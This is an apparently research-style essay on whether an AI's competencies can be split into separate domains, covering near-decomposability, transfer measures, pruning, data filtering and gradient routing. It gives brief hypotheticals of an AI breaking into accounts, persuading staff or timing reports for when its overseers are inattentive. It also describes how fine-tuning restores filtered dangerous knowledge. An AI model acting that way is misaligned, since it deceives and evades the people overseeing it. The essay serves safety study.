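Most pairs are harder to judge. Researchers may disagree about whether an AI that designs cars well is close to being able to design airplanes, or whether the first AI with superhuman skill at designing cars and their software would match people at finding mathematical proofs. Their answers depend largely on how much importance they give to general intelligence, the widely applicable capacity that lets people learn far more domains than chimpanzees can.

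The case that domains share a lot starts with an ancient Greek who compares a ship's captain with a smith. The two skills look unrelated to him because ships and anvils have little in common. Someone who knows a little neuroscience may notice that both involve organizing practiced moves into longer sequences and correcting movements as they happen. If human brains do this shared work better than chimpanzee brains, that would help explain why people are better at both trades. From this example, *general intelligence* concludes that people tend to underestimate how much domains share, because they can see the differences but not the common work. Learning more about the brain would presumably reveal more of that work, so they should raise their estimates now.

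This argument assumes that future discoveries will support the same conclusion as past ones, but the same entry mentions one that did not. Some people had seriously predicted that superhuman play at Go would require general AI, and the program AlphaGo achieved it without general AI. Researchers who are more impressed by such programs suspect that people use general intelligence on everything only because they have no other tool. They expect that a specialized design is the more natural way to build a superhuman engineer, and such an engineer might need extensive redesign before it could prove theorems.

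AlphaGo also illustrates how one missing domain can block a plan. It could not plan to tire out its human opponent with a prank call before a game, because it had no model of phones or of people. Knowing about phones alone would not have been enough, because the plan also requires knowing that losing sleep would tire the opponent. Likewise, an AI that designs grippers and understands computer accounts but not their owners could not plan to persuade a colleague to lend it an account, though it might still plan to break into the account.

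Generality also comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people are far more general than the chess computer Deep Blue, even though they cannot match the best chess programs. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the common view that intelligence is a single scale, with humans as the standard example of generality. If that view is wrong, designers could infer little from a system's overall intelligence about which of its domains are close together.

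A 2014 commenter on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* takes a middle position. The commenter suspects that the closest thing to a general intelligence module is a "skill acquisition module", which is not intelligent by itself but produces specialized modules for particular domains. If so, two finished skills could be largely separate even though the system could quickly learn either one. Designers would then have to control the learning component as well as the skills, as Drexler proposes to do by removing a trained specialist's ability to learn.

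### When a system has real parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, offered a general account of when a complex system divides into parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defines a system as nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after several days it is nearly even throughout the building. Simon describes this with a table whose entries rᵢⱼ are the rates at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature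 difference. If the table lists cubicles in the same room together, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is at most some small value ε.

The choice of ε decides what counts as a part, but in some systems a wide range of choices gives the same parts. Simon puts the strength of typical chemical bonds within molecules at 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and that of hydrogen bonds between molecules at about 10. In water, which has both, any threshold between about 10 and 80 gives the same molecules. There is a fact about where one water molecule ends because of the large gap between the strong links and the weak ones. If the links between an AI's competencies came in every strength from weak to strong, each threshold would give different domains, and none would be more correct than the others.

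Near-decomposability also allows more influence between parts than designers might want. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, but in the long run it responds to the overall state of the others, which is why the rooms end up at the same temperature. A record of past approvals could therefore gradually reveal the operators' tastes, even if very little information crossed the boundary each time.

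Simon expected complex things that evolve to be made of stable parts, and he illustrated why with two watchmakers. Their watches have 1,000 pieces each, and phone calls often interrupt their work. One watchmaker builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces. The other doesn't, so his unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, he takes about 4,000 times as long. Training a neural network can be paused without losing progress, so the watchmaker argument gives little reason to expect cleanly separated parts inside one.

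The subjects a network learns about may still divide neatly. Simon suggests that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, which he calls the "empty world hypothesis". But he leaves open how far the world has this structure, and how far it only seems to because people fail to notice the parts that don't.

### Fodor's argument that thought has no boundaries

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor divided only part of the human mind into modules. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. A module can use that database and whatever the senses are currently supplying, but not the rest of what the person knows. Fodor calls this property encapsulation and finds it in perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to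 somebody who knows they are the same length.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out Fodor's argument that the central systems, which settle beliefs, are not modular. Anything a person knows may bear on any question, and how well supported a belief is also depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, for example on whether it makes them simpler. An encapsulated system cannot weigh most of those beliefs because it has no access to them. Fodor's model is science, where "our botany constrains our astronomy" whenever somebody can find a connection. The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives the example of solar physics bearing on evolutionary theory, presumably because a Sun that was too young would have left too little time for evolution.

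A divided AI will therefore be unable to find some true explanations. Suppose the laboratory's gripper drops vials only on Fridays, because the technician who cleans it on Thursday evenings uses a different solvent. An AI confined to mechanics could not discover this, and might wrongly blame the shape of the gripper's fingers.

But Fodor's argument is about which facts could matter, however rarely they do. Simon holds that a tolerable description of reality needs to include only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions. The operators need only an adequate gripper, and they can look into the Friday problem themselves. Fodor's point is therefore a serious objection to dividing an AI that does open-ended science, but a weaker one to dividing an AI that works to a clear specification.

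Some psychologists and philosophers reply that the whole mind is modular, including the parts that reason and plan. Carruthers defends this view by weakening the definition of a module. In his sense, a module may use some outside information but not all of it, a property he calls wide-scope encapsulation. He argues in part that a mental process that consulted everything a person knew could never finish in a reasonable time. Samuels, according to the Encyclopedia, objects that a process can have access to a whole database and read only a little of it, just as a library member may borrow any book but reads only a few.

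Even if Carruthers is right, his modules would not give designers the boundary they want. A planner that can never use all of its knowledge at once might still draw on its knowledge of psychology whenever that was useful. To keep psychology out of the search for a finger shape, designers need something close to Fodor's stricter kind of encapsulation, which Fodor argues higher thought lacks.

Brain research also gives little support to the idea that each domain has its own physical location. The fusiform face area, which researchers once thought was dedicated to recognizing faces, is also active when people look at cars and birds. The same tissue can therefore handle two distinct subjects, and an engineer might find a clear boundary between two subjects but no matching boundary in a network.

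### Knowledge that fits in no single domain

Simon encountered a version of this problem in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, so an economy is nearly decomposable, except that consumption is strongly linked to almost every industry. He modified his account to give consumption a special role. Designers can do the same with arithmetic, language and causal reasoning by treating them as background and including them in every domain.

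Arithmetic seems fairly harmless as background knowledge. Language is more of a problem, because a system that learns English from ordinary text also learns what people find flattering, rude or alarming. Causal reasoning is useful in every domain. An AI that can find and change what makes a vial slip can use the same method on what makes an operator refuse a design.

Shared knowledge can also carry messages. If the mechanics and psychology components can both write to a common memory, each can influence the other through it, even if designers block direct communication between them. Designers can avoid this by fixing the shared knowledge before the task begins and making it read-only for both components.

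Other skills serve both a domain the operators want and one they don't. Predicting how a tired technician will load vials helps in designing a safer gripper, but the AI could use the same skill to predict when that technician is least likely to read a report closely. Mateusz's programming agent raises the same problem with secure and insecure code. Like driving blue and red cars, these are two uses of one skill, so there is no boundary between them, and only a limit on search could separate them.

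Boundaries can also move as a system learns. People long treated electricity and magnetism as separate subjects, until nineteenth-century physicists showed how closely they were connected. Similarly, the gripper designer could choose a finger shape and a polymer separately until it learned about materials that stiffen when squeezed. After that, the best choice of each would depend on the other. A list of domains that was reasonable before training might therefore be out of date by the end. Engineers can avoid the question by labeling the training data and treating the labels as boundaries, but the labels reflect only how people divided the subjects at the time.

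### Measuring how far apart two domains are

If domains have no obvious edges, designers can still try to measure how far apart they are. One reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 challenge proposed a principle of minimal transfer to unrelated tasks, under which an AI that proves theorems, for example, should not also be able to learn to model human behavior.

To test how close an AI is to dangerous capabilities, engineers would prepare many small datasets, each related to one such capability. Now and then during training, they would switch from the usual data to one of these datasets and watch the loss. If the loss fell quickly, or was low from the start, the AI would be close to that capability. After the test, they would restore the earlier parameters so that the AI kept nothing from it. Preferably, they would run the whole test on separate, isolated hardware. The aim is as little transfer as the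 task allows. Some transfer is necessary, since an AI with none would be just a lookup table.

The test was proposed as a way for engineers to check whether some other method had failed, not as a training target. Training directly for a good result might only add an inhibition, as in the blue-car example, and the test would then no longer measure the natural distance.

One way to turn the results into a score is to ask how many training examples a system saves. Let n(Y) be the number of examples that a system with only the background knowledge needs to become good at Y, and let n(Y | X) be the number that it needs if it is already good at X. The transfer from X to Y is then

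t(X → Y) = 1 − n(Y | X) / n(Y)

If learning to predict people takes 1,000 examples from scratch but only 450 for a system that already writes good reports, the transfer is 0.55. A full set of invented scores for three domains might look like this:

| Already good at | Transfer to mechanics | Transfer to report writing | Transfer to predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
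| Report writing | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Predicting people | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The table is not symmetric. In this example, knowing mechanics helps a system learn to write reports twice as much as knowing how to write reports helps it learn mechanics. Averaging the two figures would hide this difference, and designers need to know how much the wanted competency helps a system learn the unwanted one.

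To get domains from these scores, designers have to choose a threshold. Suppose they join two subjects whenever transfer in either direction reaches the threshold, and treat subjects joined through a third as one domain. At a threshold of 0.60, the three subjects are separate domains. At 0.50, report writing and predicting people merge, while mechanics stays separate. At 0.25, all three form one domain because report writing connects the other two, even though direct transfer between mechanics and predicting people is only 0.05.

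The number of domains also depends on the rule for joining. If designers required both directions to reach the threshold, a threshold of 0.50 would give three domains instead of two, and 0.25 would give two instead of one.

Under the original rule, any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.55 keeps mechanics apart from the other two subjects. This gives designers some reason to regard that boundary as real, although the gap is far smaller than the one between bonds in water. A system that learns only mechanics would still need 950 of the 1,000 examples to become good at predicting people, but one that also writes its own reports would need no more than about 450. This suggests that the operators would do better to give the writing to a separate system, as Drexler does with his chat-and-sketch bot.

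A more general measure counts information instead of examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T for a given model as the length of the shortest program that makes the model good enough at it:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P for which the score of P, using θ, is at least δ

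Here P is a program, θ is the model's parameters and δ is the target score. The quantity was introduced to clarify the claim that language models learn most of their knowledge in their first, broad stage of training, but it can also express how far a model is from a capability. In tests on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some tasks.

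The distance shrank during training. After the first stage, the best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After further training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance. So an engineer who measured the distance to a dangerous capability early on would have to measure it again after every later stage. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found no principled way to choose a cutoff for program length and score, so they studied the whole range of combinations.

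The knowledge a task requires can depend on the target score. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, give the example of a program that tells pictures of airplanes from pictures of fireplaces by counting blue pixels. It will be right fairly often without any information about what an airplane looks like, but a program that rarely makes mistakes must be able to tell an airplane from a fireplace painted blue. Similarly, a gripper designer could write passable reports from a template without any information about its readers, but to write excellent reports it might have to predict what those readers would misunderstand.

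Both information-based measures depend on the direction of comparison. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* explains why with an extreme case. Erasing a long text to leave an empty page takes almost no instructions, but producing the text from an empty page may take many. Achille and colleagues build this asymmetry into their distance between learning tasks. In their experiments, the distance correlated with how easily a network trained on one task could learn another.

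They also describe tasks that are close by this measure even though training on one does not lead to the other. Whether training can get from one task to the other depends partly on the method, so a network might learn slowly in a transfer test even though it needed little new information. Similarly, no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general. Researchers can prove that a capability is near by finding a short program, but failing to find one does not prove that the capability is far away. A few parameter changes, a small set of examples or a well-chosen prompt can each provide a short program, and the 2022 test tries only the examples. A fast drop in the loss is therefore good evidence that two domains are close, but a slow drop is only weak evidence that they are far apart.

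## Whether an AI can be strong in one domain and weak in the rest

An AI may have to study one domain to become good at another, even if the two are far apart. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) examine this possibility in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observing that the best systems at mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking. They ask when engineers can train a strong narrow network from scratch and whether, when they can't, they can extract one from a general network.

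### A task that needs simpler tasks first

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task made of strings of zeros and ones. Each string starts with control bits, followed by task bits. Each control bit stands for a fixed set of positions among the task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must output the parity of the task bits at that control bit's positions, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. When several control bits are on, the network must output the parity for all their positions combined.

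Here is a small example with three control bits and the task bits 101101001:

| Control bits | Positions that matter | Bits at those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 3, 7, 9 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 111 | all nine | five ones in total | 1 |

The network is not given the list of positions and has to learn it from examples. The last row is a composite task, and its answer is also the parity of the three simple answers above it (0, 1 and 0). A network that can already do the simple tasks therefore has a much easier way to do the composite one.

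The main experiment had four control bits, each assigned four positions among 64 task bits, so the composite answer depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks and the composite task in equal shares. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the composite task, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, although all of their examples were of that task, compared with a fifth for the first group.

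Parity over 16 positions is hard to learn because finding most of the positions doesn't help. A network that uses 15 of the 16 correct positions still does no better than guessing, since the bit it misses reverses the answer half the time. Training therefore has almost no signal to follow until the network is nearly right. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The four-position problem is therefore much smaller, although training doesn't try the choices one by one.

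The networks' depth also mattered. A network with two intermediate layers can compute the simple answers in one layer and combine them in the next. With a single intermediate layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task. When the researchers widened that layer to match the larger networks' number of parameters, 16 of 40 did. Learning also took much longer with a single layer. But even these shallow networks learned faster with the simple tasks than without them, so combining answers across layers can't be the whole explanation.

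Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. In most real skills, partly correct work earns partial credit. If a gripper designer's estimate of friction is slightly wrong, its design will be slightly worse, and training can correct that in small steps. Michaud and colleagues add that in many domains, developers can train good specialists using only data from that domain, and that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad range of text.

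The simple tasks that helped were components of the composite one, as arithmetic is a component of calculating stresses. The result suggests that designers may have to teach the arithmetic, which they would probably have treated as background anyway, but it gives no reason to teach psychology to an AI that designs gripper fingers. This is a problem for domaining only when an unwanted competency is itself a step toward a wanted one.

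### Cutting a narrow network out of a general one

If a narrow network can't learn a task from scratch, engineers can train a general network and then prune away the skills they don't want by removing neurons, the units that each compute one number. Michaud and colleagues switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the wanted task changed, and then removed neurons, starting with those that changed it least. Pruning separates two skills cleanly only if they use different neurons.

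Often they don't. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has to represent more features of its input than it has neurons. It therefore represents each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that two neurons represent three subjects:

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 1 | 0 |
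| Chemistry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Psychology | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When a text concerns only one subject, the rest of the network can easily identify the subject. But an engineer can't delete psychology alone by removing either neuron. Removing neuron 2 leaves a trace of psychology in neuron 1 and makes chemistry indistinguishable from it. Removing neuron 1 destroys mechanics and leaves most of psychology intact. Superposition may not be the only cause of this difficulty, since ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for keeping a skill in particular neurons.

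Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite. They then pruned the networks to preserve their ability to do one composite task and remove their ability to do the other. Accuracy on the task they wanted to keep fell quickly, but another 1,000 training steps could restore it. Because 1,000 steps are too few to learn the task from scratch, part of the original mechanism must have survived the pruning.

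In the same test, the researchers pruned the networks as far as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on the wanted task. In many networks, a little retraining then also brought back part of the unwanted skill, so the two skills were entangled. How entangled they were depended heavily on the random numbers from which training started, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently.

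A penalty during further training largely solved the problem in these small networks. Instead of minimizing the loss L alone, the researchers minimized

L + λR, where R = Σ √(Σ θᵢ²)

The inner sum covers all the parameters θᵢ of one neuron, the outer sum covers all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a neuron with parameters 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to R. Neurons that help with the wanted task lower L by enough to offset this penalty, while the parameters of the others shrink toward zero together. After 10,000 steps of this training on the wanted task, the researchers could prune more neurons without harming performance on that task, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce entanglement, but engineers can sometimes undo it, or try to prevent it during the original training.

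Michaud and colleagues also tried pruning on more natural data. They pruned a network that recognized handwritten digits into smaller ones that had to recognize only even digits, with 97% accuracy. Pruning worked better than training a small network from scratch or training one to imitate the large network's outputs. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons in the intermediate layers.

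They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialize it in Python code. Pruning and retraining again needed much less data than training from scratch. It hardly mattered which parts they removed, and they found no separate set of "Python neurons". In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. The carefully pruned model took 5,365 steps of retraining to match the original model's loss of about 1.3, and at that step a randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

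This comparison is less conclusive for the channels. Measuring the effect of every part would have taken too long, so the researchers used estimates. The estimates correlated well with the measured effects for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all for channels (0.05), so choosing channels by their estimated effects may have been close to choosing at random. The researchers also didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their skills outside Python, so the smaller Python model they made with little compute may not have been narrow.

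Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a model's ability consists of many separate mechanisms for particular tasks or a single algorithm that the model applies to everything. People who disagree about general intelligence are also divided on this question. If the mechanisms are separate, engineers should in principle be able to move the useful ones into a specialist model, but if there is a single algorithm, a specialist as strong as the general model may be hard to make.

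### What one domain's training does for another

If a model used a single algorithm in every domain, training it in any one should improve it in all the others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested this on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding each model for correct answers to 3,000 problems from one of six domains, and then tested it in all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved substantially only after training on problems of the same kind.

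Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Pretraining included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning brought that knowledge out. It included much less of the other three domains, so the models had to learn them. Training on other domains also helped less with difficult problems than with easy ones, even in mathematics and programming.

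A smaller experiment shows the same pattern more sharply. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points:

| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
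| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model's mathematics score rose by at least 18 points whatever it trained on. Its score on the logic test, about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, rose by 77 points when it trained on logic problems and by at most 13 with any other training. An engineer could therefore keep this model weak at logic by leaving logic problems out of this stage of training, but its mathematics would improve even if mathematics problems were left out.

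The order of training also mattered. The model scored 41% in science when it was trained on mathematics first and science second, but 25% in the reverse order. So later training can weaken an earlier competency without anyone intending it. The effects also differ between models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models from different developers on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other domains one model improved while the other got worse. Engineers would therefore have to measure transfer in each model they want to divide.

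A model can also gain competencies from the model that teaches it. In one common method, a student model answers questions and learns from a stronger model's assessment of its answers. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students trained this way on programming or science questions generally improved at mathematics too, although their training included no mathematics questions. The choice of teacher made more difference than the subject of the questions. Drexler's plan to train specialists on audited curricula would therefore require auditing any teacher model as well as the material.

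### Specialists trained from nothing

All these models began with broad pretraining, so the experiments can't show how strong a model could become without it. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, started from random parameters and trained some models only on mathematics problems with worked solutions, and others only on programming problems. Their mathematics model with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on AIME 2024, a difficult competition exam, compared with 67% for a pretrained model with the same later training. Their programming model with 14 billion parameters scored 51% on a test of competitive programming, compared with 60% for its pretrained counterpart. Both kinds of narrow model scored zero in the other domain.

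This is close to what domaining requires, and it is the best evidence here that strong narrow competence is possible without broad training. However, the zeros don't prove that the other competencies are missing, because the pretrained models also scored close to zero outside their specialty after the same training. One of them solved 10% of the programming problems before it was trained on mathematics and none afterward. It had probably kept much of its knowledge of programming but learned to treat every question as a mathematics problem. To find out whether a competency is missing, engineers would have to try to restore it with a little retraining, as Michaud and colleagues did.

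The narrow models also depended partly on general ones, because general models had written the worked solutions. Those solutions spell out every step, which may have given the narrow models the simpler tasks that the parity networks lacked. Some models also received a short pretraining on general text, less than a thousandth of the usual amount. In most of the larger models, this closed between 25% and 84% of the gap with the fully pretrained ones. Hassid and colleagues think the short pretraining helped mainly by providing better starting parameters and a basic grasp of language.

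Training a model on more domains can also weaken it in some of them when the total amount of training is fixed. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, pretrained models on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then repeated the training with either the programs or the mathematics replaced by more of the remaining data. Models trained on programs scored 14% lower on mathematics, on average, than models trained without them. Including mathematics raised scores by 37% on one test of competitive programming but lowered them by 17% on a test of reasoning about what programs do.

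These results seem to conflict with *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). That study gave 14 models further training on code, on ordinary language or on an equal mixture. Training that included code gave the best results on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding. The results may differ partly because the studies define code differently. Zhao and colleagues counted only bare programs, without comments or explanations, and kept documents that mix code with ordinary language in every version of their collection. They attribute much of the benefit that others found to these mixed documents. If they are right, the documents that best transfer skill between domains are also the hardest to assign to a single domain.

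Leaving a subject out of a model's training data may not keep the model weak in it. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that billion-parameter models trained on a larger share of code tended to be worse at physical reasoning (a correlation of −0.94 on one test) and somewhat better at social reasoning (0.51 on another). An AI that designs grippers would need strong physical reasoning, and its social reasoning is what we would want to limit. But these are correlations across only nine data mixtures, and small models can be a poor guide to large ones.

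### Specialists and generalists in use

Specialized models still predict the shapes of proteins better than general ones. Biohub (2026), a research organization, released ESMFold2, which builds on a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well predicted shapes match real ones, ESMFold2 scores 0.93. OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 scores 0.26 and its best internal model 0.38, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*.

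General models can match or beat specialized ones at designing new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models did so on most computational tests, drawing on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology together. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to their targets, although specialized models had helped choose the sequences and candidates. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* describes a separate test in which Anthropic's Claude models beat specialized protein models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Users can also give a general model new requirements in plain words, such as where a protein should attach, whereas a specialized model may need new software or more training.

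Driving is the other strong case for specialists. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a system with more experience on public roads than almost any other. Waymo has also put Google's general assistant, Gemini, in some of its cars, but keeps it separate from the driving. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* that passengers can ask the assistant about a building or request that the car pull over. The assistant cannot control the car's movement or route, and it receives no live driving data. Drexler's chat-and-sketch bot relates to the design generators behind it in much the same way.

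Even Waymo's driver depends on a general model during development, because it practices in a simulator based on Genie 3, which learned about the world from a huge variety of videos. The simulator can therefore produce tornadoes and elephants in the road, which cars almost never record, according to Response.jp's *Waymo、グーグル・ディープマインドと共同開発の自動運転シミュレーション発表…竜巻や象との遭遇も再現* (2026). Hassid and colleagues' narrow models learned from solutions generated by general models, and Michaud and colleagues made their best specialists by pruning general networks. Developers who want narrow products may still need a general system to develop them, and dividing the product's competencies does not limit that system.

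In many other specialties, general models have moved ahead of specialized systems. Researchers were already building AI systems to break old ciphers when general models solved dozens of them in the fall of 2026. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. AI had solved most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September.

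Carter Church, an engineer, gave the general model GPT-6 Astra a poor scan of a coded letter that Napoleon had ordered in 1809. The letter has about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the model transcribed the signs, searched the web and found a historian's table giving the meaning of 33 of them, enough to read about a third of the letter. Nobody had connected the table to this letter, perhaps because the table's title mistakenly names a General Grammont instead of Marmont. The model then helped build a program that worked out the remaining signs, some of which stood for whole French words, as Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) describes. The model ran for about six hours in total.

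### What a ban on combining domains would cost

A system confined to codebreaking could have attacked the 1,300 signs but would not have found the table, while one confined to historical archives might have found the table but could not have written the program. People could have passed results between specialized systems, but somebody would first have had to suspect that the table was relevant despite having the wrong general's name.

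A ban on combining domains would therefore be the greatest handicap in work where nobody knows beforehand which domain's knowledge will solve the problem. Examples include historical research, much of science, and diagnosing unexplained faults, such as the gripper that drops vials only on Fridays. The ban would also be a serious handicap when a domain has too little data of its own to train a specialist, or when users keep changing what they want, as they do in protein design.

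A ban on general models would reduce performance only slightly where the task is stable, data from the domain is plentiful and people can state precisely what counts as success. Predicting a protein's shape meets all these conditions, and a ban would not currently reduce performance there because the specialist model is far ahead. Driving meets them fairly well if developers may use a general model to build the simulator. Most of the gripper task does too, because its operators can specify the tests that a design must pass.

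How much the operators lose also depends on how strict the ban is. If an AI may ask for permission to combine two domains, its operators lose time on each request but can still get the result. This works best when they know the field well enough to judge the requests. Church had never tried to break a historical cipher before, so he would have had little basis for deciding in advance which competencies to let the model combine.

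## Training methods that put competencies in separate modules

When Michaud and colleagues pruned their networks, ordinary training had already mixed the skills they wanted to separate. Engineers can act earlier, either by keeping a network from learning certain things or by controlling where it stores them. Both approaches start from labeled training data, so someone has to decide which texts belong to which domain. Most researchers working on these methods want to stop people from misusing dangerous knowledge, for example to make biological weapons. They have not tested whether separation limits a system's goals, but their experiments show how far training can keep competencies apart.

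### Leaving the data out

Data filtering removes texts on an unwanted subject before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep models from learning about biological threats. They had a language model extract keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the keywords. Their stricter filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of those in pretraining and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. A looser filter sent the final stage's flagged documents to a small model that judged whether each one was about the subject, which reduced the deletions in that stage to about 5% of documents.

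O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. When the models answered questions about biological threats without seeing the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than guessing, yet they were about as good as the unfiltered model at unrelated subjects. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. A few hundred steps or fewer usually undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

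Supplying the missing information in the prompt was much easier. The researchers prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each of which a non-expert could answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts about biological threats but not the ability to use such facts. A gripper designer that had never studied psychology might likewise make good use of a description of its operators if it came across one during the task.

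Another safeguard, circuit breaking, partly solved this problem. It adjusts a trained model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing. The adjusted models resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But all the safeguards failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

Filtering seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens related to medicine instead of whole documents, which did less harm to the models' knowledge of other subjects. In their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine about 7,000-fold, measured in computation. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that actively suppressed medical knowledge. An attacker would need more than 20 times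 as many tokens as with filtering alone to bring their billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical papers.

Filtering has two drawbacks. Any text that the labels miss stays in the training data, and the model learns the unwanted subject from it. Each training run also produces only one combination of competencies, so a laboratory that wanted one model with psychology and another without it would need two runs.

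### Routing texts to their own parameters

Gradient routing keeps all the data but controls which parameters each text can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which works like this:

1. Engineers label training texts by domain and set aside a group of parameters for each label.
2. The network processes a text, and backpropagation calculates a correction for each parameter as usual.
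3. Before the update, the training program multiplies each correction by a mask. The mask is 0 for parameters that the text may not change and usually 1 for the others.
4. After training, engineers switch off the parameters that belong to an unwanted domain. Researchers call this ablating them.

For a text x with label d, the rule for updating parameter group k is

θₖ ← θₖ − η · m(d, k) · ∇ₖL(x)

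where m(d, k) is the mask. If every m is 1, this is the ordinary training rule. The mask restricts only what the network learns from a text, so parameters that the text cannot change may still help to process it. Cloud and colleagues apply the mask a little earlier, to the corrections that flow backward through chosen points in the network.

A tiny network with two modules, A and B, shows what the mask does. Each module has one parameter for mechanics and one for psychology. When the network reads a text, it adds the two modules' parameters for that subject, and the correct total is always 1. All four parameters start at 0. In ordinary training, the modules share every correction equally, so each parameter ends at 0.5. With routing, mechanics texts change only A and psychology texts change only B. The table gives the network's output before and after engineers switch off B:

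| Subject | Ordinary training, both on | Ordinary training, B off | Routing, both on | Routing, B off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Psychology | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks work perfectly when B is on. When B is off, the ordinary network loses half of its skill in both mechanics and psychology, while the routed network loses only psychology.

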